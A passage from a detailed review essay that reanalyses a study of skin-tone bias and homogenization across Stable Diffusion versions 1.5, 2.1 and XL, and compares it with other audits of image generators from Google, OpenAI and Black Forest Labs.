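Version 2.1 is about the same size as 1.5, and its developers trained it on the same collection of images with a less restrictive filter for explicit content. The main change was that OpenCLIP replaced CLIP as the text encoder. XL uses both encoders. In *SDXL* (2023), XL's developers, Podell, English and colleagues, had users pick their favorite of four pictures. One came from 1.5, one from 2.1 and two from XL, one with an extra refinement step and one without. Users picked an XL picture 85 percent of the time. Wilson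 and colleagues stress this preference to show that a better-liked generator is not necessarily a fairer one.

All three versions now have successors. Gupta and Brown tested them alongside one successor, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), and Balestri describes two commercial systems, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, as state of the art. XL's behavior still matters in practice because, according to Gupta and Brown, it remains one of the most widely adopted open versions. But a trend across three versions does not predict the next one. In Gupta and Brown's pictures of 20 occupations, the share of men rose from 77 percent in version 1.5 to 81 percent in XL, then fell to 70 percent in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

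### The headline results

Between version 1.5 and XL, the average L* for stigmatized identities fell from 66.49 to 57.49, which Wilson and colleagues report as 13.53 percent darker. The hue angle rose from 41.71° to 51.62°, which they report as 23.76 percent less red. The standard deviation fell from 10.94 to 8.16 for L* and from 13.54° to 7.33° for the hue angle.

The abstract compares XL with "previous models", but the 13.53 and 23.76 percent figures are relative only to version 1.5. XL's skin tones are 3.5 percent darker than 2.1's. About three quarters of the darkening happened between 1.5 and 2.1, which are nearly the same size, so XL's larger network cannot explain most of it.

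The figure for redness is also hard to interpret because it is a percentage of an angle, and 0° is only the direction of pure red on the color wheel. If the color's intensity stays the same, a rise from 41.71° to 51.62° lowers the redness itself (a*) by about 17 percent.

The table shows the averages Wilson and colleagues give for all 93 identities and for the control. These averages differ slightly from those in the paper's text.

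| | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| L*, stigmatized | 66.60 | 59.45 | 57.40 |
| L*, control | 66.84 | 58.13 | 58.29 |
| h*, stigmatized | 41.68° | 44.65° | 51.60° |
| h*, control | 48.09° | 47.00° | 54.95° |
| ΔE, stigmatized | 8.17 | 8.37 | 4.56 |
| ΔE, control | 7.98 | 8.39 | 4.79 |

Wilson and colleagues published these averages but did not make the comparisons with the control that follow. The subtractions, margins of error and worked examples below are also not theirs, except where the text credits them with a figure.

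### Darker skin with and without a stigma

From Stable Diffusion 1.5 to XL, average skin lightness (L*) fell by 9.20 points for stigmatized identities and by 8.55 points for the control. Only the 0.65-point difference, or 7 percent of the drop for stigmatized identities, is specific to stigma, and the rest is a general change in how the model depicts people.

The control images darkened too, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge. They call the move away from light skin encouraging, because earlier versions made nearly everyone light-skinned, but they also interpret it as a growing association between stigma and skin tones that attract discrimination. They are right in the narrow sense that someone who asks XL for a person with a stigma will on average see darker skin than a user of 1.5 would. But the trend is poor evidence that the models depict stigmatized people differently from other people,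 because someone who asks for "a person" will see almost the same change.

The comparison within each version is no more consistent. Stigmatized people were 0.24 points darker than the control in version 1.5, 1.32 points lighter in 2.1, and 0.89 points darker in XL. The change from 2.1 to XL best fits the claim of worsening bias, because the stigmatized average darkened by 2.05 points while the control lightened by 0.16.

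All these differences depend on a control average from at most 50 images per version. L* has a standard deviation of 8.16 across all of XL's images. If the control images vary as much, their average has a standard error of 8.16/√50, or about 1.15 points, and a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.3 points. The gap of 0.89 is well within that margin. The true margin may be smaller, because images from a single prompt usually vary less than images from 94 prompts, but even a standard deviation of 6 would give a margin of 1.7 points. Images from 2.1 vary more, so chance could also explain the change between 2.1 and XL.

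The significance tests compare each group with the same group in the previous version, not with the control, so they don't show whether a group's skin tones changed more than the control's. Eight of the twelve groups became significantly darker from 2.1 to XL, and the control did not. But the control has only 50 images, while the largest groups have up to 1,000, so a 2-point shift could be significant in a large group but not in the control.

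The control is also the only prompt that names no trait, and adding any trait, stigmatized or not, might change the skin tone or make the pictures more alike. In their text experiment, Mei and colleagues compared stigmatized conditions with 29 non-stigmatized ones. A similar control for images would include prompts such as "a person who has brown eyes" or "a person who plays tennis". Wording can also affect results considerably. Gupta and Brown used five phrasings for each occupation, and the share of men typically had a standard deviation of 10 to 13 percentage points across phrasings.

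### Poverty, ethnicity and the other groups

The small average gap in XL conceals very large differences between groups. The next table orders them from darkest to lightest.

| Group in XL | Entries | L* | Difference from control | h* | ΔE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 1 | 38.06 | −20.23 | 51.64° | 6.57 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 48.94 | −9.35 | 54.73° | 5.04 |
| Other | 20 | 55.14 | −3.15 | 52.10° | 4.82 |
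| Religion | 4 | 55.46 | −2.83 | 51.92° | 5.10 |
| Drug use | 5 | 57.54 | −0.75 | 44.75° | 6.38 |
| Control | 1 | 58.29 | | 54.95° | 4.79 |
| Mental illness | 6 | 58.57 | +0.28 | 53.25° | 4.56 |
| Diseases | 20 | 59.05 | +0.76 | 51.01° | 3.93 |
| Physical traits | 12 | 59.54 | +1.25 | 53.61° | 4.04 |
| Profession | 3 | 59.60 | +1.31 | 51.36° | 5.43 |
| Disability | 11 | 61.01 | +2.72 | 49.53° | 4.09 |
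| Sexuality | 3 | 61.57 | +3.28 | 51.75° | 4.40 |
| Education | 1 | 63.32 | +5.03 | 53.41° | 4.94 |

Seven of the twelve groups, containing 56 of the 93 identities, are lighter on average than the control, and most groups are lighter than the control in every version. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that stigmatized people tend to be darker than the control in most cases across all versions. The group averages do not support this conclusion, though the results for individual identities may.

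The socioeconomic status group has only one entry, "working class or poor". Without that entry and the seven ethnic identities, the remaining 85 have an average L* of 58.32, almost exactly the control's 58.29. The overall average also depends on how many entries each group has, so the 20 diseases count for more than the single entry on poverty. Weighting every group equally would double the gap to the control, to 1.8 points.

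XL's 20-point gap for "working class or poor" is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 images. The gap was 5.6 points in version 1.5 and 5.2 in version 2.1. This increase is the clearest sign in the study that one version depicts a stigma more stereotypically than its predecessors.

Low status in general does not explain the gap, since people with "less than a high school education" are the lightest-skinned group in the table. The words "high school" may have prompted images of light-skinned students, or the unusual phrasing may have had some other effect. Because each of these two stigmas had only one prompt, the effect of the trait can't be separated from the effect of the wording.

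Lighting could also contribute to the gap. Podell and colleagues trained XL partly with offset noise, which makes it easier for a diffusion model to produce pictures that are very dark or very bright overall. If XL shows poverty in dim light despite the word "daylight", the measured L* will fall. But to account for the whole gap, dim light would have to lower L* by 20 points, more than three times the largest shift that Thong and colleagues got by relighting portraits.

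A separate experiment with different wording makes it less likely that the result came from how the prompts were phrased. Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026), in *GLEaN*, gave 40 short prompts to XL, including "a homeless person", "a welfare recipient", "a felon" and "a lawyer". For each prompt, they aligned the generated faces and took the median value of every pixel to make one composite portrait. They matched the skin in each portrait to the nearest tone on the Monk scale. Portraits of marginalized and criminal identities had significantly darker skin than the others, and those of white-collar workers had lighter skin. The type of identity accounted for 59 percent of the variation in skin tone.

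Ding and colleagues had only 40 data points, one for each composite, and did not correct for lighting. They also had no plain "person" prompt, so they could compare the portraits only with one another. Still, two teams found darker skin for poor or marginalized people in XL, using different prompts and different ways of summarizing the pictures. The evidence from Wilson and colleagues on crime is less specific because their "other" group includes divorce and voluntary childlessness as well as a criminal record, gang membership and drug dealing. The group's average was 3 points below the control, but that difference cannot be traced to particular identities.

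The gap for ethnicity is large but harder to call a bias, because these prompts themselves suggest a skin tone. The change from version 1.5 to XL is more informative. L* fell by 13.29 points for the ethnic identities, 4.74 points more than for the control. That extra drop is slightly larger than random variation in the two control averages would normally produce.

Wilson and colleagues say in their introduction that people with stigmatized identities became 21.36 percent darker and 29.81 percent less differentiable, but these figures cover only the seven ethnic identities. They take the figures as evidence that newer versions link people of color more strongly with stigma. Darker skin in these images cannot show that the generator links people of color with disease, crime or any other stigma, because being a person of color is itself the stigmatized identity in these prompts.

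Lower L* does not necessarily mean more people of color either. Gupta and Brown used software to estimate the apparent race of the people in their occupational pictures. It classified 56.7 percent as white in version 1.5, 57.1 percent in 2.1 and 60.7 percent in XL. Their prompts differed from those of Wilson and colleagues, and they checked the software by hand only for gender. Still, if the general darkening that Wilson and colleagues measured came from more Black or South Asian people, one would expect the share of white people to fall, but it rose slightly.

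XL may simply make skin darker than earlier versions did. *TrueSkin* (2025) tested whether generators follow an explicit request for a skin tone, using 200 images per tone. XL often produced deeper tones when the prompt asked for light skin, and it was also unreliable when the prompt asked for dark skin. Other words in the prompt affected the skin tone even when the prompt specified one.

### Redder skin, and conditions that color it

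On average, stigmatized people have redder skin than the control in all three versions, by 6.4° in 1.5, 2.4° in 2.1 and 3.4° in XL, where this is true of every group. Wilson and colleagues report the redness but treat the shift toward yellow as a sign of worsening bias, because they associate yellower skin with discrimination. By that reasoning, XL should disadvantage people *without* a stigma, whose skin is the yellowest. The change from 1.5 to XL fits their argument somewhat better, as skin shifted toward yellow by 9.9° for stigmatized identities and 6.9° for the control. But because stigmatized people had redder skin to begin with, the larger shift brought them closer to the control.

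Six of the 93 identities directly affect skin color: current and past psoriasis, scars on the face, chest and limbs, and multiple tattoos. They cannot account for most of the redness. Even if each had a hue angle 20° below the other identities, the average for all 93 would fall by only 1.3°. The physical traits group, which includes the scars and tattoos, is also closer to the control in hue than most groups in XL. Drug use is by far the reddest group, 10.2° below the control. XL may give drug users flushed or damaged skin or place them in warmer light, and either could be a stereotype, though not one about complexion.

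The average also combines pictures of people of different sexes and ages. A prompt about prostate cancer practically specifies a man, one about a past abortion practically specifies a woman, and "old age" specifies the age. Makeup on women or blotchy skin on old people would shift the measurements. Comparing each stigma with a control of the same sex and age would remove much of this effect. Wilson and colleagues provide their data and code, so researchers could also reduce the effect without new images by leaving out these stigmas and the conditions that change skin color.

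### How uniform the skin tones are

Wilson and colleagues' best-supported general finding is that XL produces less varied skin tones than its predecessors. The mean ΔE from a prompt's average color was about 8 in the older versions and is below 5 in XL. But since version 1.5, it has fallen nearly as much for the control (3.19 points) as for the stigmatized identities (3.61 points). In XL, the stigmatized identities average 4.56 and the control averages 4.79. If the ΔE values of single control images have a standard deviation of about 3, chance alone could move the control average by 0.8, so the difference of 0.23 could easily be due to chance.

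Wilson and colleagues rely on a different comparison, reporting that 64.82 percent of XL's images of stigmatized people have a ΔE below the control's average. That share would normally exceed half even if stigma made no difference, because a distance cannot be less than zero, while a few images very far from the average color can raise the average distance. For example, if a prompt produces eight images at a distance of 3 and two at a distance of 13, the average distance is 5, and 80 percent of the images fall below that average.

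In the older versions, most images of stigmatized identities fell below the control's average ΔE even though their skin tones were about as varied overall. In version 1.5, stigmatized identities had a slightly higher mean ΔE than the control (8.17 against 7.98), yet 60.48 percent of their images fell below the control's average. In 2.1, the two means were almost equal and the share was 60.29 percent. The right baseline is therefore closer to 60 percent than to 50, and XL exceeds it by only 4 or 5 percentage points. A direct test would count how many of the control's own images fall below the control's average.

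The published abstract of Wilson and colleagues' paper gives 60.29 percent as the figure for XL, but the body of the paper reports that figure for version 2.1. The abstract also describes it as a share of identities, while in the body it is a share of images.

The figures for visible variety contain another inconsistency. According to the paper, 66.89 percent of XL's images of stigmatized people have a ΔE below 5, the threshold for a noticeable difference, compared with 31.49 percent in version 1.5 and 29.91 percent in 2.1. The paper gives the increases as 37.40 and 38.98 percent, but these shares differ by 35.40 and 36.98 percentage points. Either the share for XL should be 68.89 percent or both increases are 2 points too high. The increase is large either way, but the control's average in XL is also below 5, so the loss of visible variety affects pictures of people in general.

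Compared with photos of real faces, XL's range of lightness is 19 to 32 percent narrower. Its range of hue is 46 to 56 percent narrower than in two of the collections but 36 percent wider than in the Chicago Face Database. A likely explanation for this exception is that the Chicago photographers used controlled lighting, which removed color casts. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the database's small size may be the cause, but this is unlikely, because a small sample makes a standard deviation less precise without making it much smaller, and 739 faces are enough to estimate it closely. If lighting is the cause, the database is the fairest comparison for hue as well as for lightness, and XL has too little variety only in lightness.

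According to the abstract, Stable Diffusion also homogenizes racial and ethnic identities more than other stigmatized or non-stigmatized ones. This is roughly true of version 1.5, where their ΔE of 7.18 was the second lowest of the twelve groups, but not of XL, where their ΔE of 5.04 was higher than that of the control and seven other groups. The most uniform groups in XL were diseases, physical traits and disability. The ethnic identities lost 30 percent of their variety between the two versions, while the control lost 40 percent. Pictures of one ethnic group may still show far less variety than the real population, but Wilson and colleagues did not compare them with photos of real people from that group.

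### Hypodescent

Wilson and colleagues also claim that Experiment 4 provides the first evidence that a text-to-image generator shows hypodescent, the assignment of people of mixed ancestry to the lower-status group. Most multiracial people in the United States identify as white and something else, but the people that versions 2.1 and XL depict as multiracial have an average L* below 60, the cut-off for dark skin. They conclude that the generators align multiracial people with their more stigmatized ancestry.

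But the control, "a person", also falls below the cut-off in both versions, at 58.13 and 58.29, so it would show hypodescent by the same test. A score below the cut-off therefore doesn't show whether a generator darkens multiracial people in particular or makes people in general slightly darker than 60.

A real test needs both parent groups. If a generator shows hypodescent, multiracial people should be darker than the midpoint between them:

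L*(multiracial) < [L*(white) + L*(minority)] / 2

The list has no prompt for white people, because being white is not a stigma in the United States. If the control is used in their place, the midpoint between the control and Black people in XL is (58.29 + 32.68)/2, or about 45.5. An average of 50 for multiracial people would then be "dark" by the cut-off, even though it is closer to the control than to the average for Black people. The multiracial prompt also does not specify the person's ancestries, so researchers would need separate prompts, for example for a person with one Black and one white parent.

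Wilson and colleagues also cite earlier evidence from CLIP. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, took portraits from the Chicago Face Database and used an image generator to morph faces of Black, Asian and Latino people into faces of white people of the same sex. They made 1,000 series of 21 images for each pairing. For every image, they checked whether CLIP rated it as more similar to the text "a photo of a white person" or to the same text with the minority group in place of "white". The table shows how often CLIP rated the minority label as more similar for the image exactly halfway between the two faces.

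| Morph | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian–white | 89.1% | 47.2% |
| Latino–white | 75.8% | 45.2% |
| Black–white | 69.7% | 53.8% |

Without bias, each figure should be about 50 percent. CLIP shows strong hypodescent for women, a little for Black–white men and none for the other men. Psychologists have found the opposite pattern in people, with more hypodescent for men than for women. Wolfe and colleagues also found that, across the morphs, an image's similarity to "person" correlated much more strongly with its similarity to "white" (0.60 to 0.82) than with its similarity to the minority label (0.11 to 0.40). They conclude that CLIP treats white as the default race.

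This makes hypodescent in Stable Diffusion plausible, but the two results do not fit together well. Version 1.5 is the only one of the three that relies on the original CLIP alone, yet its images of multiracial people are not below the cut-off. The effect first appears in version 2.1, which uses OpenCLIP instead. The tasks also differ, since Wolfe and colleagues tested how CLIP labels an existing face, while a generator produces a face from a label. If people mostly write "multiracial" under photos of people who look neither white nor Black, a generator could learn a medium complexion from those captions without any rule about ancestry.

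In every version, the images of Black people have the darkest skin of the seven ethnic identities, and their average L* fell from 45.88 in version 2.1 to 32.68 in XL. Volunteers' measured lightness in the experiment by Cook and colleagues ran from about 30 to 70, so XL's average Black person is close to the dark end of that range. Pixels and instrument readings are not strictly comparable, but an average this low suggests that XL generates few Black people with medium or light skin, although many real Black people have it. L* for "working class or poor" fell even more between the same two versions, by 14.87 points, which contradicts Wilson and colleagues' view that darkening of this extent is unique to Black people. They attribute the darkening to increased stereotyping.

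### Model collapse as an explanation

Wilson and colleagues suggest that XL has less variety because of model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define this as a process in which one generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data with its output. Rare cases disappear first, and later the variety shrinks overall. The main cause is that a limited sample can miss rare cases. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a generator's pictures shows a certain skin tone, and developers train the next generator on a random 1,000 of its pictures. The chance that none of them shows that tone is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If none does, and the developers add no real photos, the new generator has no examples of that tone to learn from.

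Real data can prevent much of the damage. When Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a language model on its own output, performance dropped, but keeping 10 percent of the original data in each round reduced this to a minor loss. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found eight definitions of model collapse. They argue that the most alarming predictions unrealistically assume developers throw away all earlier data after each round. But they consider the loss of rare cases a real threat, particularly to marginalized groups.

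Wilson and colleagues did not test their explanation, and the published facts about XL give it little support. Podell and colleagues say only that they trained XL on an "internal dataset", so outsiders do not know whether it contained any generated images. Wilson and colleagues also point to new data augmentation in XL and suggest limiting "synthetic or augmented training data". But the changes in XL do not add artificial images. The developers told the network the original size of each training image and how they had cropped it. Giving it the size let them keep small images that they would otherwise have had to discard. These made up 39 percent of the data, so keeping them should, if anything, have preserved variety.

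XL still produces very dark skin, with an average L* of 32.68 for Black people and 38.06 for poor people, but it seems to do so only for certain prompts. The gap between the lightest and darkest group averages grew from 9 points in version 1.5 to 25 in XL, or from 7.5 to 13 without the two groups that have a single entry. XL's pictures vary more between prompts than version 1.5's do, although those from the same prompt are more alike.

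A simpler explanation than model collapse is that XL associates each description with a narrower range of appearances. Its two text encoders may give the words more influence over the picture, or its developers may have chosen training images with more consistent lighting and style. To distinguish these explanations from model collapse, researchers would have to train generators that differ only in their share of synthetic training images and compare the skin tones they produce.

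Removing synthetic images from the training data will not help if XL follows narrow associations between words and looks. Wilson and colleagues also propose using ΔE in fine-tuning to reward a generator for varied skin tones. This could increase the variety within each prompt whatever the cause, but it would not by itself correct the average, so images for "working class or poor" could remain 20 points darker on average than the control. A generator could also earn the reward by varying the lighting instead of the people.

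## Audits of other image generators

Wilson and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion versions 1.5 to XL. Other audits cover newer versions and generators from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. Most of their prompts describe jobs, places or simply "a person", and few mention an illness, a disability or any other stigmatized identity.

### Early audits of Stable Diffusion

In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022, usually cited as 2023) gave Stable Diffusion ten short descriptions of people and made 100 pictures for each. The faces for "a poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing" had dark skin and features stereotypically associated with Black people. When the prompt was "a white poor person", most of the faces still had darker skin, with a few typically white features such as blue eyes.

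These findings come from looking at the pictures, not from measuring skin tone. Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking examples, partly because research suggests that vivid images move people to act more than statistics do. Their examples show that the pattern exists but not how strong it is.

One audit measured race in generated pictures of people in ten occupations. It used CLIP to convert portraits from the Chicago Face Database into vectors, averaged the vectors for each racial group, and assigned each generated face the race of the nearest average. By this method, 99 percent of the generated software developers were white, compared with 56 percent of software developers in the United States.

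Wilson and colleagues found a weaker pattern for poverty. In version 1.5, people described as "working class or poor" had darker skin than the control, but their average L* of about 61 was still just on the light side of the usual cut-off. The two results don't contradict each other, because the prompts differed, but the link between poverty and dark skin evidently depends on the wording or on how researchers define dark skin.

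For Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), reporters generated 5,100 pictures with Stable Diffusion, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime. They calculated the average color of the facial skin in each picture and assigned that color to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, counting types IV to VI as dark. Later papers describe this method differently. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, by Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), describes Bloomberg as using human annotators and the Monk scale in one passage and the Fitzpatrick scale in another. According to Bloomberg's own description, the reporters used the Fitzpatrick scale and judged only gender by eye.

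About 70 percent of the generated fast-food workers had dark skin, although 70 percent of American fast-food workers are white. For CEOs and lawyers, the share with dark skin was below 20 percent. The choice of job therefore had a large effect on skin tone. The comparison with the workforce is less reliable, because some white people have Type IV skin and a plain average counts shadows as skin color. It also doesn't show exaggeration for every job, since more than 80 percent of American CEOs and lawyers are white and the pictures of them were fairly close to that figure.

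In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) examined whom Stable Diffusion 2.1 depicts when a prompt doesn't specify gender or nationality. They generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts, which combined "a person", "a man", "a woman" or "a person of nonbinary gender" with a continent, a country or no location. They used CLIP to calculate the similarity between the images for two prompts, averaged over all 2,500 pairs. Images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.77 to those of "a person from the USA" and 0.31 to those of "a person from Papua New Guinea".

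CLIP similarity also reflects clothing, background and style, so these scores don't measure skin tone. Ghosh and Caliskan call the default person light-skinned because that is how the pictures looked to them. But when Wilson and colleagues measured their own control pictures from the same model version, the average lightness (L*) was 58.1, which counts as dark under the cut-off of 60. The two prompts differ slightly, but the findings probably disagree mainly because this cut-off classifies as dark many people whom most viewers would call light-skinned.

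### Neutral prompts in two commercial generators

In February 2026, Balestri published an audit of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. The four prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic". Each system made 400 pictures per prompt, for a total of 3,200. Face-analysis software estimated race and gender, and a separate program matched skin color to the Monk and Fitzpatrick scales.

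| | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as white | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Classified as women | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Average Monk tone, lowest to highest prompt | 4.2 to 5.1 | 3.4 to 3.9 |
| Fitzpatrick Types I and II | 54.6% | 91.7% |
| Fitzpatrick Type III | 30.1% | 8.1% |
| Fitzpatrick Types IV to VI | 15.3% | 0.3% |

(The Fitzpatrick rows average the figures that Balestri gives for each prompt.)

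The two systems look almost the same by race but differ greatly by skin tone. The software classified none of Gemini's pictures as Black, and 38 of GPT's 1,600. For the prompt "a person", 71 percent of Gemini's pictures had Type III skin or darker, compared with 6 percent of GPT's.

Most of Gemini's medium-toned people must be people the race software classified as white, because only 65 of Gemini's 1,600 pictures received another label. Even if all 65 came from the prompt "a person" and had medium or dark skin, more than half of the 400 pictures for that prompt would still show someone labeled white with Type III skin or darker. The race software uses the whole face, including the shape of the nose and eyes, while the skin-tone program uses only color, so a tanned person with European features can be classified as both white and medium-toned. The race software may also have mislabeled some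 people, for example by classifying Latino or Middle Eastern faces as white.

Makeup may also affect these figures, since Balestri noticed that both systems often gave women blush and warm-toned contouring. The program can classify skin with blush as darker even when its lightness stays the same, because it compares the whole color with each tone on the scale. For example, a scale might have a light tone with L* 75, a* 6 and b* 16, and a next darker tone with L* 65, a* 14 and b* 22. A face with L* 71, a* 8 and b* 18 has a Euclidean distance of 4.9 from the light tone and 9.4 from the darker one. If blush raises a* to 14, the distances become 9.2 and 7.2, so the program assigns the face the darker tone.

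But blush may not explain much of the difference between the two systems. In GPT, the prompt "someone" produced 72.5 percent women and "a human being" produced 0.8 percent, yet the average Monk tone was slightly lighter for "someone" (3.42 compared with 3.50). In Gemini, "someone" and "a person" both produced at least 99 percent women, but their average tones were 4.49 and 5.14. Balestri reports that women had darker measured skin than men. Since Gemini made about three quarters of all the women in the audit, much of that difference could come from Gemini's generally darker skin tones.

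Which system appears to vary skin tone more also depends on the scale, so a claim that either one homogenizes people would too. For "a person", 94 percent of the people GPT generated fell into two Fitzpatrick types, while most of Gemini's were spread over three. On the Monk scale, GPT's output varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.48 compared with 0.61 for Gemini.

### Comparing generators with census data

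Mucher and colleagues published their audit in November 2026. They borrowed an idea from American discrimination law, where courts have accepted features such as a person's name or neighborhood as indirect evidence of racial bias. Their prompts describe a person by job, place of origin or surname and never mention race. The US Census Bureau publishes the racial makeup of each of these groups, so every prompt has its own reference figures.

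The team chose 50 jobs, 50 places and 50 surnames. For each one, they made 100 pictures with each of three generators, 45,000 in total. The generators were Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and Flux Schnell from Black Forest Labs. The prompts asked for a plain ID-style photo with a neutral expression and a clean background. All three generators are fast, cheap versions, so the results may not hold for the same companies' slower versions.

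A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the race of each generated person. The team then compared the result with the census using the total variation distance:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the share of pictures in racial group x, and Q(x) is that group's share in the census. The distance is the share of pictures that would have to change group to match the census. If a city is 60 percent Black and 30 percent white, and a generator shows 20 percent Black and 70 percent white people, the distance is ½ · (0.4 + 0.4), or 0.4. With 100 pictures per prompt, a generator whose odds of showing each group exactly matched typical American shares would still score about 0.06 instead of a perfect 0, because of chance.

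| Generator | Distance from census | Average L* of people classified as Black | Average similarity of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flux Schnell | 0.310 | 48.0 | 0.500 |
| Imagen 4 Fast | 0.312 | 50.1 | 0.592 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.452 | 31.5 | 0.614 |

Flux and Imagen had almost the same distance score, but that score doesn't show which groups a generator leaves out. Imagen showed too many white people and especially few Black people. Its share of Black people was below the census figure for every prompt where that figure was above 5 percent, and only 172 of its 15,000 pictures showed someone classified as Black. Stable Diffusion often showed too few white people and too many Asian people, for instance when the prompt asked for a CEO. All three generators came close to the census figures for surnames with a clear national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim.

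Gemini's classification is reliable for some groups but not for others. Two members of the team classified 300 of the pictures, and their agreement with Gemini was substantial overall, with an average kappa of 0.715 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the Hispanic category, kappa was only 0.463. Gemini often classified people as Hispanic when the human raters saw them as white.

The people Stable Diffusion 3.5 depicted as Black had far darker skin than those from the other two generators. Their average lightness (L*) of 31.5 is close to the 32.7 that Wilson and colleagues measured in Stable Diffusion XL, though XL's prompt, unlike these, named the group. The classifier probably relied partly on skin tone, which would lower the average for all three generators but can't easily explain a gap of more than 16 points between them. Stable Diffusion may therefore still depict Black people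 with a narrow range of very dark tones, while the other two favor medium tones.

Mucher and colleagues also looked for colorism within a group. People classified as Black tended to have lighter skin in images from job prompts than in those from place and surname prompts, most noticeably in Flux. To test whether light skin was associated with success in Flux's images, the team compared skin lightness with the median earnings for each job and found no statistically significant relationship.

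Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the widest range of skin tones of the three generators, but its pictures were the most alike, both when whole pictures were compared with CLIP and when faces were compared with face-recognition software. For example, "a person from Oakland" and "a person from Queens" had a facial similarity of 0.838, close to the maximum of 1. An audit that measured only skin tone would have ranked this generator as the most diverse, even though it evidently gave many people nearly the same face.

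People with darker skin also had more similar faces than people with lighter skin in all three generators. The largest difference was in Imagen, where faces with a lightness (L*) below 40 had an average similarity of 0.405, compared with 0.183 for those between 40 and 55. But Imagen produced only 40 faces that dark. Although they form 780 pairs, a few near-identical faces from the same prompt could raise the average. The face-recognition software may also contribute to the difference. Balestri cites an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found very large differences between demographic groups in how often such software mistakes two people for the same person. If the software makes this mistake more often for dark-skinned people, their faces will seem more alike than they are.

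### Developers' own tests

Developers can run much larger tests than outside researchers, but they choose which results to publish. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the image generator built into GPT-4o with the older DALL·E 3, using prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". It has more detail than Google's report on Imagen 3, which counts the prompts whose images show homogeneous skin tones.

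OpenAI sorted skin tones into four categories. It cites the Monk scale but doesn't say which of the scale's ten tones belong to each category. The results below are for pictures of one person.

| | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 59% |
| Medium | 10% | 29% |
| Dark | 0% | 12% |
| Very dark | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts with more than one category in 20 pictures | 61% | 96% |
| Entropy | 0.18 | 0.50 |

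The new generator's skin tones are clearly less uniform, although the share of people with very dark skin rounds to zero for both generators. The percentage of prompts with more than one skin-tone category is a lenient measure, because a prompt counts even if 19 people have light skin and one has medium skin. A generator that gave 90 percent of people light skin for every prompt would produce more than one category for about 88 percent of prompts. DALL·E 3 did so for only 61 percent, so for many prompts it must have generated almost only light-skinned people.

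Entropy is a stricter measure. For k categories with shares p_i, scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

H = −Σ p_i · log(p_i) / log(k)

Entropy is 0 if everyone falls into one category and 1 if all categories have equal shares. GPT-4o's overall skin-tone shares of 59, 29 and 12 percent would give an entropy of 0.67 if every prompt had the same mix, but the reported figure is 0.50. If OpenAI averaged the entropy over prompts, as its description suggests, the people generated for a typical prompt varied less than those in the whole test. Having only 20 pictures per prompt lowers entropy by only about 0.04. The rest of the gap implies that some prompts produced lighter-skinned people and others darker-skinned people. OpenAI doesn't report which prompts did so, although that information matters most for judging stereotypes.

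OpenAI also checked for the opposite error, which is adding diversity when the prompt implies people of a particular race or gender. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* recounts that critics faulted Google's Gemini for this in 2024, and also Meta's image generator, which produced racially diverse pictures of the Founding Fathers. On prompts of this kind, GPT-4o showed the expected attributes 97 percent of the time and DALL·E 3 did so 92 percent of the time. OpenAI could score these pictures because it knew what the people should look like. A prompt such as "a person who is homeless" doesn't imply a particular race or gender, and OpenAI says its data doesn't suggest a single correct balance for such prompts.

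In OpenAI's test, 67 percent of the people GPT-4o generated were white, while Balestri found 96.9 percent for GPT Image 1.5, a later system. The generator's output may have become less diverse, but the tests also differed in almost every other way. OpenAI included jobs and moods in its prompts and used different race categories. Testing whether the generator changed would require running the same prompts and classifier on both versions.

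OpenAI has since released two more generators, ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5. OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for version 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) report no test of skin tone, race or gender. They mainly report how often the safety system lets through forbidden pictures, such as sexual or hateful ones. Version 2.5 showed a forbidden hateful picture in 0.36 percent of tests with prompts designed to produce one. A filter that examines each picture separately can't detect a skin-tone stereotype.

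### Reward models as a possible source of skew

Reward models, as well as training data, may contribute to a light-skinned default. These programs score a picture's quality or how well it fits its prompt, and some learn from people's choices between pictures. Developers use the scores to select training images, adjust a trained generator, and pick the best of several pictures. If a reward model gives higher scores to pictures of white people, each of these uses can make light-skinned people more common in the output.

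Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested this by leaving the generator unchanged and adjusting only the random noise it starts from. They searched for noise that made the generator answer "a photo of a doctor" with, for example, an Asian woman. A program then changed the noise in small steps to raise the score:

ε_new = ε + η · ∇[K(ε) + λ · R(G(ε, p), p)]

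Here ε is the noise, G(ε, p) is the image the generator makes from ε and prompt p, and R is the reward model's score. K keeps the noise close to ordinary random noise, η is the step size, and λ sets the weight of the score. ∇ is the direction in which the bracketed sum rises fastest.

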